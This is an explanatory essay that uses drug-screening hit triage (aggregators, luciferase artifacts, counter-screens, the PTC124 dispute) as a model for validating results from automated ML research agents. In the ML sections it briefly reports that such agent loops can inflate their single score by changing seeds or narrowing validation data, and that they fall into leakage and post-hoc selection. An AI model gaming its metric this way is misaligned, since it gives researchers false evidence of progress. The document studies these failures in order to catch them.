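# High-throughput screening hit triage as a model for validating automated ML results

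## How a drug screen and an automated research loop produce candidate results

High-throughput screening is a method of early drug discovery in which robots test a large collection of chemical compounds, often hundreds of thousands, for an effect on a protein, a cell or a parasite. A compound that scores above a set threshold in this first test is called a hit. Many hits prove to be of no use, some because they scored well by chance and others because they interfered with the test without acting on the biology being studied. Screening laboratories therefore put their hits through an ordered series of follow-up tests, called hit triage, before chemists spend months working on them.

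An automated research agent in machine learning (ML) is an AI system that proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and judges the results with little human input. Such an agent can try dozens or hundreds of small changes to a training program overnight and keep the ones that raise the score. Each kept change resembles a new hit from a drug screen, because it has done well once, in one test, for reasons not yet known. Hit triage, which is based on how a screen produces hits, is one model for sorting these results.

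### From compound library to hit list

A screening campaign begins with a compound library, a physical stock of chemicals. *High-throughput screening identifies a trafficking corrector for long QT syndrome–associated KCNQ1 variants* describes a library at Vanderbilt University of about 100,000 purchased compounds, which the university's scientists chose for chemical variety and keep frozen in a solvent. The target is whatever the drug should act on, which may be as narrow as the contact between two proteins or as broad as a living parasite. The assay is the test that measures an effect on the target as a number.

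*Gametocyte-specific and all-blood-stage transmission-blocking chemotypes discovered from high throughput screening* (Paonessa, Siciliano and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for compounds that kill gametocytes, the stage of the malaria parasite that mosquitoes pick up from human blood. The parasites carried the gene for a luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. Only living gametocytes glow, so the assay counts a loss of light as a loss of parasites. It is easy to forget that this is an inference once the numbers are in a spreadsheet, and much of hit triage exists to check inferences of this kind.

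The robots work on plastic plates with a grid of small wells, commonly 384 to a plate. *A high-content AlphaScreen™ identifies E6-specific small molecule inhibitors as potential therapeutics* describes a screen of 5,040 compounds against a protein of the human papillomavirus. A dispenser put 75 billionths of a litre of each compound into its own well. The proteins and detection beads were added next, the sealed plates stood for four hours, and a plate reader measured the signal. Each compound was tested only once, at one concentration. This makes screening a large library affordable, but it means that whether a compound advances depends on a single measurement.

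The next step is to set the threshold for calling a compound a hit. Paonessa and colleagues tested 119,059 compounds and counted as hits those whose activity was at least three standard deviations above the average, which worked out at 41% inhibition. That gave 960 hits, or 0.81% of the library. Three standard deviations is only a convention. *Development and application of a high-throughput screening assay* used two, because its malaria protein was expected to be a hard target and a lower threshold would give more hits to work with. *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* screened 25,608 compounds with a flat cut-off of 50% inhibition, and 409 passed. A lower threshold lets in more weak but real compounds and also more noise. Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence* calls a hit "the beginning of an investigation," and screeners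 accept the noise because they plan to test the hits again.

### From code edit to kept edit

An automated research loop has fewer components than a drug screen. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) treats the trial as the basic unit, consisting of a hypothesis, a code edit, an outcome from an evaluator that the agent does not control, and feedback for the next proposal. The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small repository in which an agent repeatedly modifies a language model's training script. The same method can be applied to any task that can be scored quickly and automatically. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes the setup as a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file.

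Most of the edits are modest. Those that *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces from one such loop include changing an optimizer constant from 0.95 to 0.97, replacing one normalization layer with another, and using a longer context with fewer sequences in each batch.

*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) states its acceptance rule exactly. The task is to mark the solar panels in an image. The agent may change the training program, including the loss function, the optimizer and the way the program varies its training images, but it cannot touch the evaluator or the network's architecture. After each edit the model trains for 3,600 seconds. The evaluator then scores it on 256 validation images by how well the marked areas overlap the true ones. Write m(c) for the score of the current program c, and Δ for the proposed edit. The edit stays if

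m(c + Δ) > m(c)

and otherwise the program returns to its earlier state. A crashed run counts as a rejection. Each campaign stops at 24 experiments, including the unedited baseline.

The agent in the solar-panel loop never trains on those 256 validation images, but every decision to keep an edit depends on their score. This makes them a selection set rather than a held-out set, which is data that played no part in any such decision.

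| Role | Drug screen | Automated research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Compound | Code edit |
| Measurement | Assay | Evaluation on the selection set |
| Rule for keeping | Threshold, often three standard deviations above the mean | Acceptance rule, often any score above the current one |
| Candidate that passes | Hit | Kept edit |

In a drug screen, a compound's result does not depend on which compounds the robot tested before it. In the research loop, each kept edit becomes part of the program the agent builds on next, so a false hit enters the baseline. The screener also sets the hit threshold well outside the noise, while the solar-panel loop accepts any improvement, even one in the fourth decimal place.

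### What share of the hits is real

How far to trust a hit list depends on three quantities, and the assay's quality is only part of the story. Let π be the fraction of candidates that truly work, d the chance of detecting one that does, and α the false-positive rate, meaning the chance that a candidate that does not work passes anyway. Out of N candidates, Nπ truly work, and Nπd of these pass. The other N(1 − π) do not work, and N(1 − π)α of them pass as well. The true share is the fraction of all passing candidates that are real, and N cancels:

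true share = πd / [πd + (1 − π)α]

Statisticians know this quantity as the positive predictive value.

Suppose a library of 100,000 compounds contains 50 that are truly active, and the assay detects 80% of active compounds and wrongly passes 0.5% of inactive ones. It will find 40 of the 50 active compounds and also pass about 500 of the 99,950 inactive ones. About 7% of the roughly 540 hits are therefore truly active.

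These figures describe a reasonably good assay. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* reports a similar check of a test for compounds against the Chagas disease parasite. With a known inhibitor scattered over two plates, the test detected every treated well and had a specificity of 99.4%, which is a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Most hits in the example are false because π is so low, even though the assay is informative. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) separates the assay's influence from that of π by defining leverage as the ratio of d to α, which is how many times likelier a candidate is to pass if it works than if it does not. Here the leverage is 0.8 / 0.005 = 160. The odds that a compound is active are 1 to 1,999 before testing. Multiplying them by 160 gives about 1 to 12.5, which is the same 7% as before.

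By the same formula, catching all 50 active compounds would raise the true share of hits only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to 44%. The share falls when active compounds are rarer. *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening* (2026) describes a search for a new antimicrobial in which true hits were expected to be perhaps as rare as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the assay in the example would pass about 500 false compounds for, on average, less than one true one. The paper's first analysis flagged 1.1% of the compounds, and none of the most promising had proved to be a true hit when the paper was written.

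For an automated research loop, π is unknown. It depends on how good the agent's ideas are and how much room for improvement the starting program has left. The false-positive rate is easier to reason about. If edits have no effect and scores vary at random between training runs, the first edit beats the baseline half the time. Later edits succeed less often because they must beat the highest score so far, and the n-th edit succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1). Over the 23 edits that follow the baseline in a campaign of 24 experiments, these probabilities add up to about 2.8, so an agent with no good ideas would report nearly three improvements on average.

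A stricter rule helps less if the number of tries also grows. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) imagines an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the usual 5% significance level. About a hundred would look significant even if all 2,000 were false. In his simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, in which some effects were real, 41% of the discoveries from this naive approach were false.

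### Random error and reproducible artifacts

The false-positive rate lumps together two kinds of mistake that call for different remedies.

Random error comes from things that vary between runs of a test, such as a badly filled well or a fluctuation in the reader. If all 500 false hits in the example were of this kind, each would have a 0.5% chance of passing an identical second test, and two or three would remain. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* reports a screen of about 78,500 compounds that gave 439 hits. Repeating the same assay over a wider range of doses took little work and removed 241 of them, leaving 198 (45%).

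An artifact is a positive result that has a cause other than the effect claimed. Many artifacts return each time someone repeats the same test. A compound that blocks luciferase darkens the well in a light-based assay every time, whether or not it harms any parasites. The Chagas team tested for this with 1,027 "nuisance" compounds, chosen to expose common kinds of assay interference, in which a compound changes the readout without acting on the target as intended. Repeat runs agreed closely, with a squared correlation of 0.95, yet 239 of the compounds (23.3%) scored as hits. The assay was especially sensitive to compounds that interfere with luciferase. The 0.6% error rate from the two plates with the known inhibitor did not reveal this problem, presumably because those plates contained nothing that could interfere.

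Paonessa and colleagues ran into the same problem in a real drug screen. If their measurements had been only normally distributed noise, about 160 of the 119,059 compounds would have passed their threshold of three standard deviations. In fact 960 passed, so chance cannot account for most of the hits. They retested the hits on the same parasite line at three concentrations, checked them for toxicity to human cells, and took 638 forward. They then tested these on two other parasite lines that used different luciferases as reporters. Of the 638, 331 (52%) showed little activity in either line, and only 185 (29%) were active in both. The researchers concluded that luciferase inhibition can be a major source of confusion in such a screen. The evidence is strong, but the lines also differed in other ways, and each measurement was made only once.

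Screeners use two kinds of test to catch errors that repeating an assay cannot reveal. A counter-screen tests for one specific alternative explanation, such as inhibition of luciferase. An orthogonal assay measures the same effect with a method that does not share the original assay's weaknesses. According to Rockefeller University's guide, agreement between independent methods is often more informative than repeating the same measurement.

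The most obvious random error in ML is seed noise, the change in a score when only the random seed of a training run changes. The seed is the number that fixes details such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A clear case of a reproducible artifact is leakage, in which information from the evaluation data reaches training or model selection. If copies of the validation images are in the training set, the score will be high with every seed. Sargsyan applies the same distinction to statistical corrections, noting that a stricter threshold deals with the hundred chance findings but cannot make a result valid if the model has already been exposed to the test data.

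Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use a fishing analogy in *Phantom Evidence* to distinguish selection from leakage. Selection is like fishing dozens of times and reporting only the largest catch, which makes lucky results routine. Leakage is like stocking the pond beforehand, so that a large catch is not evidence of skill. They add that successes sharing a shortcut or a contaminated dataset are correlated, so the evidence from them soon stops growing, and ten reruns of a leaky experiment provide little more evidence than one.

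Automated research systems produce errors of both kinds. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used controlled experiments to test two prominent open-source "AI scientist" systems for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. They found several, of varying severity. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that loops with a single score can raise that score by changing the seed or narrowing the validation data. Rerunning with new seeds exposes a lucky seed but not narrowed validation data, because the rerun uses the same data.

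A chance result can also behave like a reproducible artifact. An edit may happen to suit the 256 images in a selection set and no others, in which case rerunning it on those images will reproduce the result. Only new data will expose it as luck, so before trusting a repetition, a researcher has to check what was varied.

### More results than people can check

*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito et al., 2025) argues that AI systems now generate hypotheses quickly, while verification still relies on slow, manual work by experts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, reports that the gap between generation and verification is widening in most disciplines.

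Google DeepMind also describes candidate results in terms close to a screener's. Its agent for finding algorithms, AlphaEvolve, generates many candidate programs, keeps the highest scorers and builds the next generation from them. In fields such as materials science, DeepMind calls the top scorers "leads, not final results", since someone still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it. *When AI Does Science* (2025) similarly treated the discoveries of KOSMOS, an AI scientist it tested on radiation biology, as preliminary hypotheses and compared each with a simple null model.

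An ML result should be easier to reproduce than a drug-screen hit because a rerun takes a computer rather than a laboratory, but it still requires the original code and run records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable research systems, most of them computational. They found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a particular run.

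## Why most hits in a drug screen are artifacts

Artifacts reappear when the same test is repeated because their cause is still in the well. The most common cause is that many organic molecules clump together in water, and the clumps disable proteins. Irwin, Duan and colleagues call this the dominant mechanism of artifactual protein inhibition and count more than 12,000 molecules that researchers have found to behave this way. Other compounds cause artifacts by glowing, absorbing light, blocking the enzyme that produces the assay's signal, or reacting chemically with the protein.

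### How clumps of molecules disable an enzyme

Screeners had long known of hits that made poor starting points for drugs. These compounds inhibited dissimilar proteins, and changes to their structure barely altered their potency. A compound that fits a particular pocket of a protein should gain or lose potency when its shape changes.

In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening*, McGovern, Caselli, Shoichet and colleagues (2002) looked for the cause. They began with 15 hits from earlier screens against targets as different as a malaria enzyme, the insulin receptor and a prion. All 15 also inhibited several unrelated enzymes, including beta-lactamase, which bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics.

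The researchers first ruled out two ordinary explanations, that the compounds bonded permanently to the enzyme and that they unfolded it. After dilution, the enzyme regained full activity with the screening hits but stayed inactive with a known irreversible inhibitor. If the hits worked by unfolding the enzyme, urea should have made them stronger, because it also unfolds proteins, but it either had no effect or made them weaker.

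The first sign that the 15 hits shared a mechanism came when the team raised the concentration of beta-lactamase from 1 to 10 nanomolar. The compounds were present at micromolar concentrations, about a thousand times higher, so the extra enzyme should have made no difference, and it made none for a well-behaved inhibitor. But for the 15 hits, the concentration of compound needed to halve the enzyme's activity (the IC50) rose between 4-fold and more than 50-fold.

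This makes sense if the inhibitor is a particle rather than a single molecule. Suppose there are 10,000 molecules of compound for every molecule of enzyme. If the compound clumps into particles of 10,000 molecules, there is only one particle per enzyme molecule, and after a tenfold increase in enzyme each particle has to disable ten enzyme molecules. The particle size is only illustrative. McGovern and colleagues took a figure of about 10,000 from work on beta-carotene, where several clusters of that size make up one particle.

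They then looked for the particles directly. Light scattering indicated that the first nine hits formed particles roughly 95 to 400 nanometres in diameter, while beta-lactamase measures 6.5 nanometres at its longest. Electron microscope images of two of the compounds showed spheres. Dialysis, which washes small molecules out through a membrane, gave further support. It restored the activity of enzyme treated with an ordinary inhibitor, but enzyme treated with the hits stayed inactive, as one would expect if the particles were too large to pass through the membrane.

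The team also tested 30 compounds from the screening library of the drug company Pharmacia, and 20 of them were also aggregators. This brought the total to 35 of 45 compounds, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how common aggregators are, because the Pharmacia sample was weighted toward compounds that had already been hits in several screens. The team did not determine whether the enzyme sticks to the particle's surface or sinks into it. Later work suggested that it sticks to the surface and partly unfolds there.

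### The detergent test

A small amount of detergent breaks up the particles that aggregators form, or keeps proteins from sticking to them, but does not affect most enzymes and ordinary inhibitors. Screeners therefore run the same test with and without detergent. If detergent removes the inhibition, the compound was probably acting as an aggregator.

*Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors* describes one version of the detergent test for aggregators. The researchers mixed each compound, at 10 micromolar, with AmpC, a beta-lactamase from the bacterium *E. coli*. They ran three samples with 0.01% of the detergent Triton X-100 and three without, and measured how fast the enzyme broke down a substrate that changes colour. A compound counted as an aggregator if detergent changed the enzyme's activity by more than 30% and the difference was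 statistically significant. The controls were a known aggregator and two drugs that do not aggregate. Aggregate particles trap many kinds of protein, so a sensitive enzyme like AmpC can be used to detect them even though it was not the compounds' intended target.

High potency does not rule out aggregation. *Evaluating Known Zika Virus NS2B-NS3 Protease Inhibitor Scaffolds* cites a series of compounds that appeared to inhibit cruzain, an enzyme of the Chagas disease parasite, at low nanomolar concentrations, but aggregation explained the result. Some other cruzain inhibitors both aggregate and bind to the enzyme properly, so a compound with a positive detergent test may still have real activity.

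The same paper points out that drugs in successful clinical use can aggregate at high concentrations. Whether a compound aggregates depends on its concentration and what else is in the solution. A chemist can reject a hit for aggregating in one assay without concluding that the molecule could never be a drug.

### What remained of 1,274 hits against AmpC

The detergent test let researchers measure how much of a hit list came from aggregation. In *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library*, Feng and colleagues (2007) tested 70,563 molecules from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection against AmpC, each at seven or more concentrations, with and without detergent. To check the results, they bought 31 of the molecules separately and retested them by hand, and 29 behaved as the large screen had indicated.

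Babaoglu and colleagues then worked out why each of the 1,274 hits had scored (*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase*, 2008). This is unusual, since most laboratories stop investigating a hit once they have a reason to drop it.

| Explanation of the hit | Number | Share of 1,274 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator, by the detergent test | 1,204 | 94.5% |
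| Beta-lactam that bonds to the enzyme | 25 | 2.0% |
| Promiscuous compound that bonds to proteins | 12 | 0.9% |
| Aggregator or irreproducible result | 33 | 2.6% |
| Specific, reversible inhibitor | 0 | 0% |

The 25 beta-lactams were real inhibitors. Finding them showed that the assay could detect such compounds, but they belong to the same chemical family as penicillin and gave chemists nothing new to work on. The share of true hits was 2% if the beta-lactams count as successes, and zero if the purpose was to find a new inhibitor that binds specifically and reversibly.

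Repeating the original test would have done little to improve the list. At most 33 hits failed because their results did not repeat, and the aggregators would presumably have inhibited the enzyme again in each detergent-free run. Adding an inexpensive detergent at the start would have cut the list to about 70 compounds, of which 25, or 36%, were real inhibitors.

The screen also missed some compounds. Babaoglu and colleagues used docking, in which a program fits each molecule into a three-dimensional model of the protein, to choose molecules from the same library for testing at higher concentrations. Of the 16 they tested, two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray structures confirmed the predicted fit. The team then made related compounds and improved the affinity to 8 micromolar, which is still weak for a drug. The last row of the table is therefore empty because of both the concentrations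 used in the screen and the contents of the library.

More recent work confirms that inhibitors of AmpC can be found. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* used docking to choose compounds for the enzyme, tested them at up to 300 micromolar and measured full dose–response curves for 28 inhibitors. Its protocol still includes a test for aggregation.

The verdict on a hit can depend on its intended use. The US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences lists *ML025*, a compound that bonds to AmpC, as a chemical probe, or tool for studying the protein, and cites the 2008 paper for its discovery. ML025 halves AmpC's activity at 0.066 micromolar. It is about 6,200 times weaker against cruzain, but only nine times weaker against another enzyme on the centre's list. A laboratory might accept that ninefold margin in a research tool but not in a drug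 candidate.

### Compounds that change the light

Most assays turn a biological event into a light signal, and some compounds affect the light directly. A fluorescent compound adds its own light. A coloured compound absorbs light on its way to the detector, and a quencher prevents a fluorescent dye from glowing. Whether any of these produces a false hit depends on whether active compounds should raise or lower the signal. If they should lower it, a quencher looks active, while a fluorescent compound may hide a real effect.

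Interference of this kind can be fairly easy to spot. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Interference and Artifacts in High-content Screening*, a chapter on assays that photograph cells through a microscope, notes that such compounds often give brightness readings far outside the range of the untreated wells. Dead cells cause a similar problem because they round up and concentrate some dyes until they are bright enough to saturate the camera. The chapter also warns that lint from laboratory coats can scatter light across an image and register as an object.

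Other compounds interfere with the assay's own components. Some assays use biotin, a vitamin, to attach a protein to a bead. David, Walsh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High-Throughput Screening Assay Technologies* that a compound resembling biotin can compete for the place on the bead. The protein falls off and the signal drops, even though the compound has not affected the biological interaction.

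Luciferase assays are vulnerable in a similar way because the signal depends on a second enzyme. In the Chagas parasite assay from *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors*, the target is the proteasome, a large complex that cuts up proteins. The proteasome cuts a supplied substrate to release a form of luciferin, which luciferase then uses to make light. This last reaction consumes ATP, the cell's energy carrier, so the test mixture also contains a system for replenishing it. A compound can reduce the light by blocking the proteasome, the luciferase or the ATP supply, and the light reading doesn't show which. The researchers discovered this problem when they tested a set of nuisance compounds. Before screening 18,098 compounds, they built a counter-screen that detects interference with luciferase or the ATP supply.

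### Reactive compounds, redox cyclers and impurities

A reactive compound bonds chemically to the protein, often at a cysteine, an amino acid with an exposed sulphur atom. It can disable any protein that has a cysteine in a sensitive place. Bonding to the target can be useful, as it is with penicillin, but a compound that bonds to almost anything is a problem. *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity* (Bajorath, Greenlee and Lowe, 2014) names two chemical families, isothiazolones and rhodanines, as common examples. Both are on the list of PAINS, substructures that turn up in hits from many unrelated assays.

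Redox cyclers damage proteins indirectly, by producing hydrogen peroxide. Biochemists often add a reducing agent to an assay to keep the protein working. A redox cycler takes electrons from this agent and passes them to dissolved oxygen, which becomes hydrogen peroxide and oxidizes the protein. The compound can then react again, so a small amount can keep producing peroxide. The enzyme really does lose its activity, but the compound may never have bound to it. Bajorath and colleagues give the toxoflavins as an example.

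An impurity can make an inactive compound look active. Stock solutions may contain leftovers from synthesis or substances that formed as the compound decayed in storage, and repeat tests from the same bottle will reproduce the false result. A chemist can check for impurities by making a fresh, pure batch, but a pure compound can also produce an artifact. The Zika study describes two compounds whose inhibition, even after resynthesis, came from aggregation.

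Results produced by any of these mechanisms can still look orderly. Bajorath and colleagues warn that artifacts can produce an apparently normal dose–response curve, with more compound giving more effect. Artifacts can even produce an apparent relationship between a compound's structure and its strength. Some do show warning signs, and Shoichet (2006) lists unusually steep curves and high sensitivity to assay conditions among them. In the AmpC screen, steep curves were more common among aggregators, but the link was too weak for a chemist to rely on the curve alone.

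### How the rate changes with the assay and the library

The AmpC figures come from a test that was unusually prone to false hits from aggregators. *Molecules screened for aggregation*, the web page where Shoichet's laboratory released the data, describes AmpC as sensitive to inhibition by aggregators, and the screeners deliberately ran the test without detergent. A comparison with a different enzyme is therefore useful.

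In *Quantitative Analyses of Aggregation, Autofluorescence, and Reactivity Artifacts*, Jadhav, Ferreira and colleagues (2010) screened 197,861 compounds against cruzain. Adding detergent suppressed about 93% of the original hits. Only 1.8% of the hits were fluorescent, and 1.5% contained reactive or otherwise unwanted chemical groups. The team had reason to expect more of both, because cruzain relies on a reactive cysteine, which should attract reactive compounds, and the assay used short-wavelength light, at which many organic molecules fluoresce. The mix of false positives varied little between the library's sources.

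The cruzain campaign had a better outcome. In a companion paper, also from 2010, Ferreira and colleagues reported that 146 well-behaved inhibitors remained after they had rejected 99% of the hits. Aggregators dominated the hits in both campaigns, but only the other one ended without a new inhibitor of the kind its chemists wanted. The two campaigns are not fully independent evidence for the high rate of aggregation, because the same NIH centre and Shoichet's group took part in both. Both also measured that rate without detergent, and a laboratory that puts detergent in its assay from the start should see far fewer aggregators.

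*Novel scaffolds for inhibition of Cruzipain identified from high-throughput screening* describes a much smaller screen against cruzipain, the natural form of cruzain. Only six of the 15 hits gave consistent results in a second round. Five failed to inhibit the enzyme again, and four appeared to activate it. Some of this may have been random error. But the researchers had also doubled the amount of enzyme, which by itself would weaken inhibition by an aggregator, so the failures cannot confidently be attributed to chance.

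The most common artifacts vary with the target and the readout. According to the Assay Guidance Manual, screens against enzymes with a catalytic cysteine tend to pick up reactive compounds, and screens against enzymes that depend on a metal atom tend to pick up compounds that bind metals. Cell assays that respond to oxidation pick up redox-active compounds. Screens with a luciferase readout, such as the malaria screen by Paonessa and colleagues, can pick up luciferase inhibitors. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose of the screen, since killing cells is an artifact in many assays but may be the desired effect in cancer research.

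The artifact rate of most screening campaigns is unknown because nobody has measured it. David and colleagues found that of 432 screens AstraZeneca had run with three common light-based technologies, 36 (8%) had a matching artifact assay. This assay contains every ingredient except the target protein, so it reveals compounds that change the signal even when the target is absent. It detects only interference with the technology, and would miss a compound that disables the target by reacting with it.

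### PTC124 and the dispute over a luciferase hit

The best-known dispute over a possible reporter artifact concerns PTC124, later named ataluren, a compound from the US company PTC Therapeutics. Some genetic diseases result from a nonsense mutation, a misplaced stop signal in a gene. The ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, halts at this signal and leaves the protein unfinished. PTC wanted a drug that would let the ribosome read through the misplaced signal.

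The company's scientists put a misplaced stop signal into the gene for firefly luciferase and put the gene into cells. A compound that caused read-through would make the cells produce more full-length luciferase, and therefore more light. They screened about 800,000 compounds, and chemists developed PTC124 from the results. In *Nature* in 2007, Welch and colleagues reported that PTC124 also restored dystrophin, the muscle protein missing in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in cells and mice.

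In 2009, Auld and colleagues, mostly at the NIH, offered another explanation for the light. They found that PTC124 binds tightly to firefly luciferase and can make the cells brighter even though it inhibits the enzyme. Without any drug, cells make a little complete luciferase by accident. A bound inhibitor protects this luciferase from breaking down, so it builds up over the hours of the experiment. The scientist then adds a reagent rich in the enzyme's substrates, which displace much of the inhibitor, and the extra luciferase gives more light. When Auld and colleagues used an unrelated luciferase, from the sea pansy *Renilla*, the apparent read-through disappeared.

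PTC's scientists replied that their case did not rest on luciferase, and pointed to the dystrophin results. This was reasonable, because a compound can both stabilize luciferase and cause read-through. In 2013, McElroy and colleagues tested PTC124 with a range of other reporters and found no read-through, although an antibiotic known to cause read-through did so in the same tests. In 2016, however, a group that included PTC scientists reported that the compound influences which amino acid the ribosome inserts at a stop signal. There is strong evidence that PTC124 distorts the firefly assay, but its effect on the ribosome is still disputed.

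Patients received the drug while this argument continued. The European Union conditionally authorized it in 2014 for some patients whose Duchenne muscular dystrophy comes from a nonsense mutation. The US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve it in 2017. Later trials missed their main goals, but this does not rule out read-through, because the drug could cause too little of it to help. The European Medicines Agency concluded that the trials did not confirm a benefit, and in March 2025 the European Commission decided not to renew the authorization.

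## How screeners test hits, in what order, and the dispute over PAINS filters

Battlefield triage sorted the wounded into those likely to live, those likely to die, and those whom immediate care might save. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* (Dahlin and Walters, 2014) describes screening hits in much the same way. Some will probably survive further study, some are hopeless, and others might succeed with more work. Laboratories can't afford to run every test on every hit, so they have to decide which tests to run first and which hits to give up on.

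### The usual order of tests

Laboratories merge, skip or rearrange the steps below to suit the target and the assay, but most campaigns include some version of them.

| Step | What it removes | What it cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | Chance results, such as those from a badly filled well | Artifacts that return under the same conditions |
| Dose–response curve | Compounds whose effect does not grow with the dose | Artifacts that also grow with the dose |
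| Structural filter | Members of chemical families with a bad record | Troublesome compounds from other families |
| Counter-screen | Compounds that produce one particular kind of artifact | Every other kind of artifact |
| Orthogonal assay | Compounds that affect only the first assay's readout | Compounds that disable the protein non-specifically |
| Fresh sample, with identity and purity checks | Mislabelled, decayed or contaminated samples | Pure compounds that cause artifacts |
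| Tests of close analogues | Hits whose activity makes no chemical sense | Families whose interference varies with structure |
| Direct evidence of binding | Compounds that never attach to the target | Compounds that attach without a useful effect |

Screeners usually run cheap tests first to leave fewer compounds for the expensive ones. A computer can apply a structural filter in seconds, and a repeat test uses robots and stock solutions the laboratory already has. X-ray crystallography can handle only a few compounds at a time. *A pragmatic approach to hit validation following biochemical high-throughput screening* (Martin, Rigoreau and McLoughlin, 2017) describes how this works at Cancer Research UK. A screen of its library of more than 200,000 compounds typically gives about 1,000 hits, and triage reduces them to two or three chemical families with at most a handful of compounds each.

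The price of a test is only part of the calculation. Suppose test A costs a per compound and removes a fraction r of the compounds it receives, while test B costs b and removes a fraction s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b per starting compound, and running B first costs b + (1 − s)a. A should therefore go first when

a/r < b/s

The test with the lower cost per compound removed should go first, so an expensive test can go early if it removes nearly everything. The rule depends on each test removing the same fraction of compounds whenever it is run, which is only roughly true when two tests catch the same artifacts.

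Dahlin and Walters also advise teams to set strict decision points early. They have seen projects gain so much momentum that the people involved found it hard to admit defeat.

### Following 1,587 hits against a fungal enzyme

In *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* (2013), Dahlin, Sinville and colleagues took their hits through most of these steps while looking for a way to treat fungal infections. Rtt109 is a fungal enzyme that attaches small chemical tags called acetyl groups to histones, the proteins that package DNA. Deleting its gene makes the fungus *Candida albicans* less virulent in mice. Humans have no protein with a similar sequence, so a drug that blocked Rtt109 might harm the fungus without harming the patient.

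The assay measures a by-product of the reaction instead of the histones themselves. Rtt109 takes each acetyl group from a molecule called acetyl-CoA and leaves behind CoA, which has an exposed sulphur group. At the end of the test, a dye binds to this sulphur and glows. If a compound blocks the enzyme, less CoA forms and the well is dimmer. But a compound can also dim the well by quenching the dye's glow or by reacting with the CoA or the dye.

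The team screened 225,703 compounds at 10 micromolar, with a threshold of three standard deviations. This gave 1,587 hits, about five times as many as normally distributed noise would produce. The team started without detergent but added it after about a third of the library, because many early hits looked like aggregators. The share of compounds that cut the signal by more than half then fell from 0.62% to 0.18%. The detergent probably explains much of the drop, but the two parts of the screen also used different compounds.

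| Step in the Rtt109 campaign | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Screen of 225,703 compounds | 1,587 hits |
| Structural filter | About half removed, leaving roughly 800 |
| Counter-screen without proteins | Most compounds with more than 50% interference removed |
| Dose–response curve | More than half of the remainder removed |
| Fresh powder | About half of the new samples confirmed |
| Antibody test of the histones | 6 of 54 selected compounds passed |
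| Radioactive test of the histones | 3 compounds confirmed |

The structural filter removed compounds containing PAINS substructures, thiols, maleimides or some other groups likely to react with the dye or the CoA. It halved the list without any experiments, but it gave no evidence about any individual compound. Dahlin and colleagues acknowledge that it may have discarded real inhibitors.

The counter-screen used the original assay's conditions without the enzyme or the histones. The team replaced acetyl-CoA with ready-made CoA, in amounts chosen to match the brightness of an uninhibited reaction and a half-strength one. With no enzyme to inhibit, any compound that changed the signal had to be interfering with the measurement. The team tested each compound in duplicate at 10 and 20 micromolar. A compound can both interfere with an assay and inhibit its target, so this step may also have removed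 some real inhibitors.

A variation on this test helps to identify the kind of interference. The dye and CoA react until the glow is steady, and then the robot adds the compound. A compound that dims the well at this point is probably a quencher. One that dims the well only when it is present from the beginning has probably reacted with the CoA or the dye before they could join. Neither version can detect an aggregator or a compound that reacts with the enzyme, because neither contains the enzyme.

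Counter-screens can also produce artifacts. *Fragment-Sized Thiazoles in Fragment-Based Drug Discovery Campaigns* describes three tests for redox cyclers. One compound glowed so strongly that it interfered with one of the fluorescent tests, but not with another that used a different dye. The researchers therefore recommend using more than one readout for the counter-screen as well.

The Rtt109 team next measured dose–response curves at eight concentrations from 40 nanomolar to 125 micromolar, which also served as the repeat test. They expected real inhibitors to be rare and weak, so they rejected only compounds with no visible response. A retest in the same well could have reproduced an error from the original screen, in which inhibition readings fell from the top row of each plate to the bottom, possibly because of how the plates sat in the oven.

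The team then bought fresh powder of every remaining compound. About half of the new samples gave a measurable IC50, typically between 5 and 25 micromolar, and nearly all of those passed the counter-screen again. The surviving compounds had now shown the same effect repeatedly, at several doses and in fresh samples, and the most obvious kind of interference seemed to be ruled out.

The orthogonal assay used antibodies that recognize acetylated histones, so it measured the reaction's intended product instead of the leftover CoA. The team tested 54 compounds, chosen for their curves and chemical structures, and only six clearly reduced acetylation. The other 48 had dimmed the well reproducibly for some reason that the counter-screen did not detect. A few may have been real inhibitors too weak for the antibody test to detect, but the team treated the inactive compounds as artifacts. A further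 assay, which tracked radioactive acetyl groups onto the histones, confirmed three of the six, or 0.2% of the original hits.

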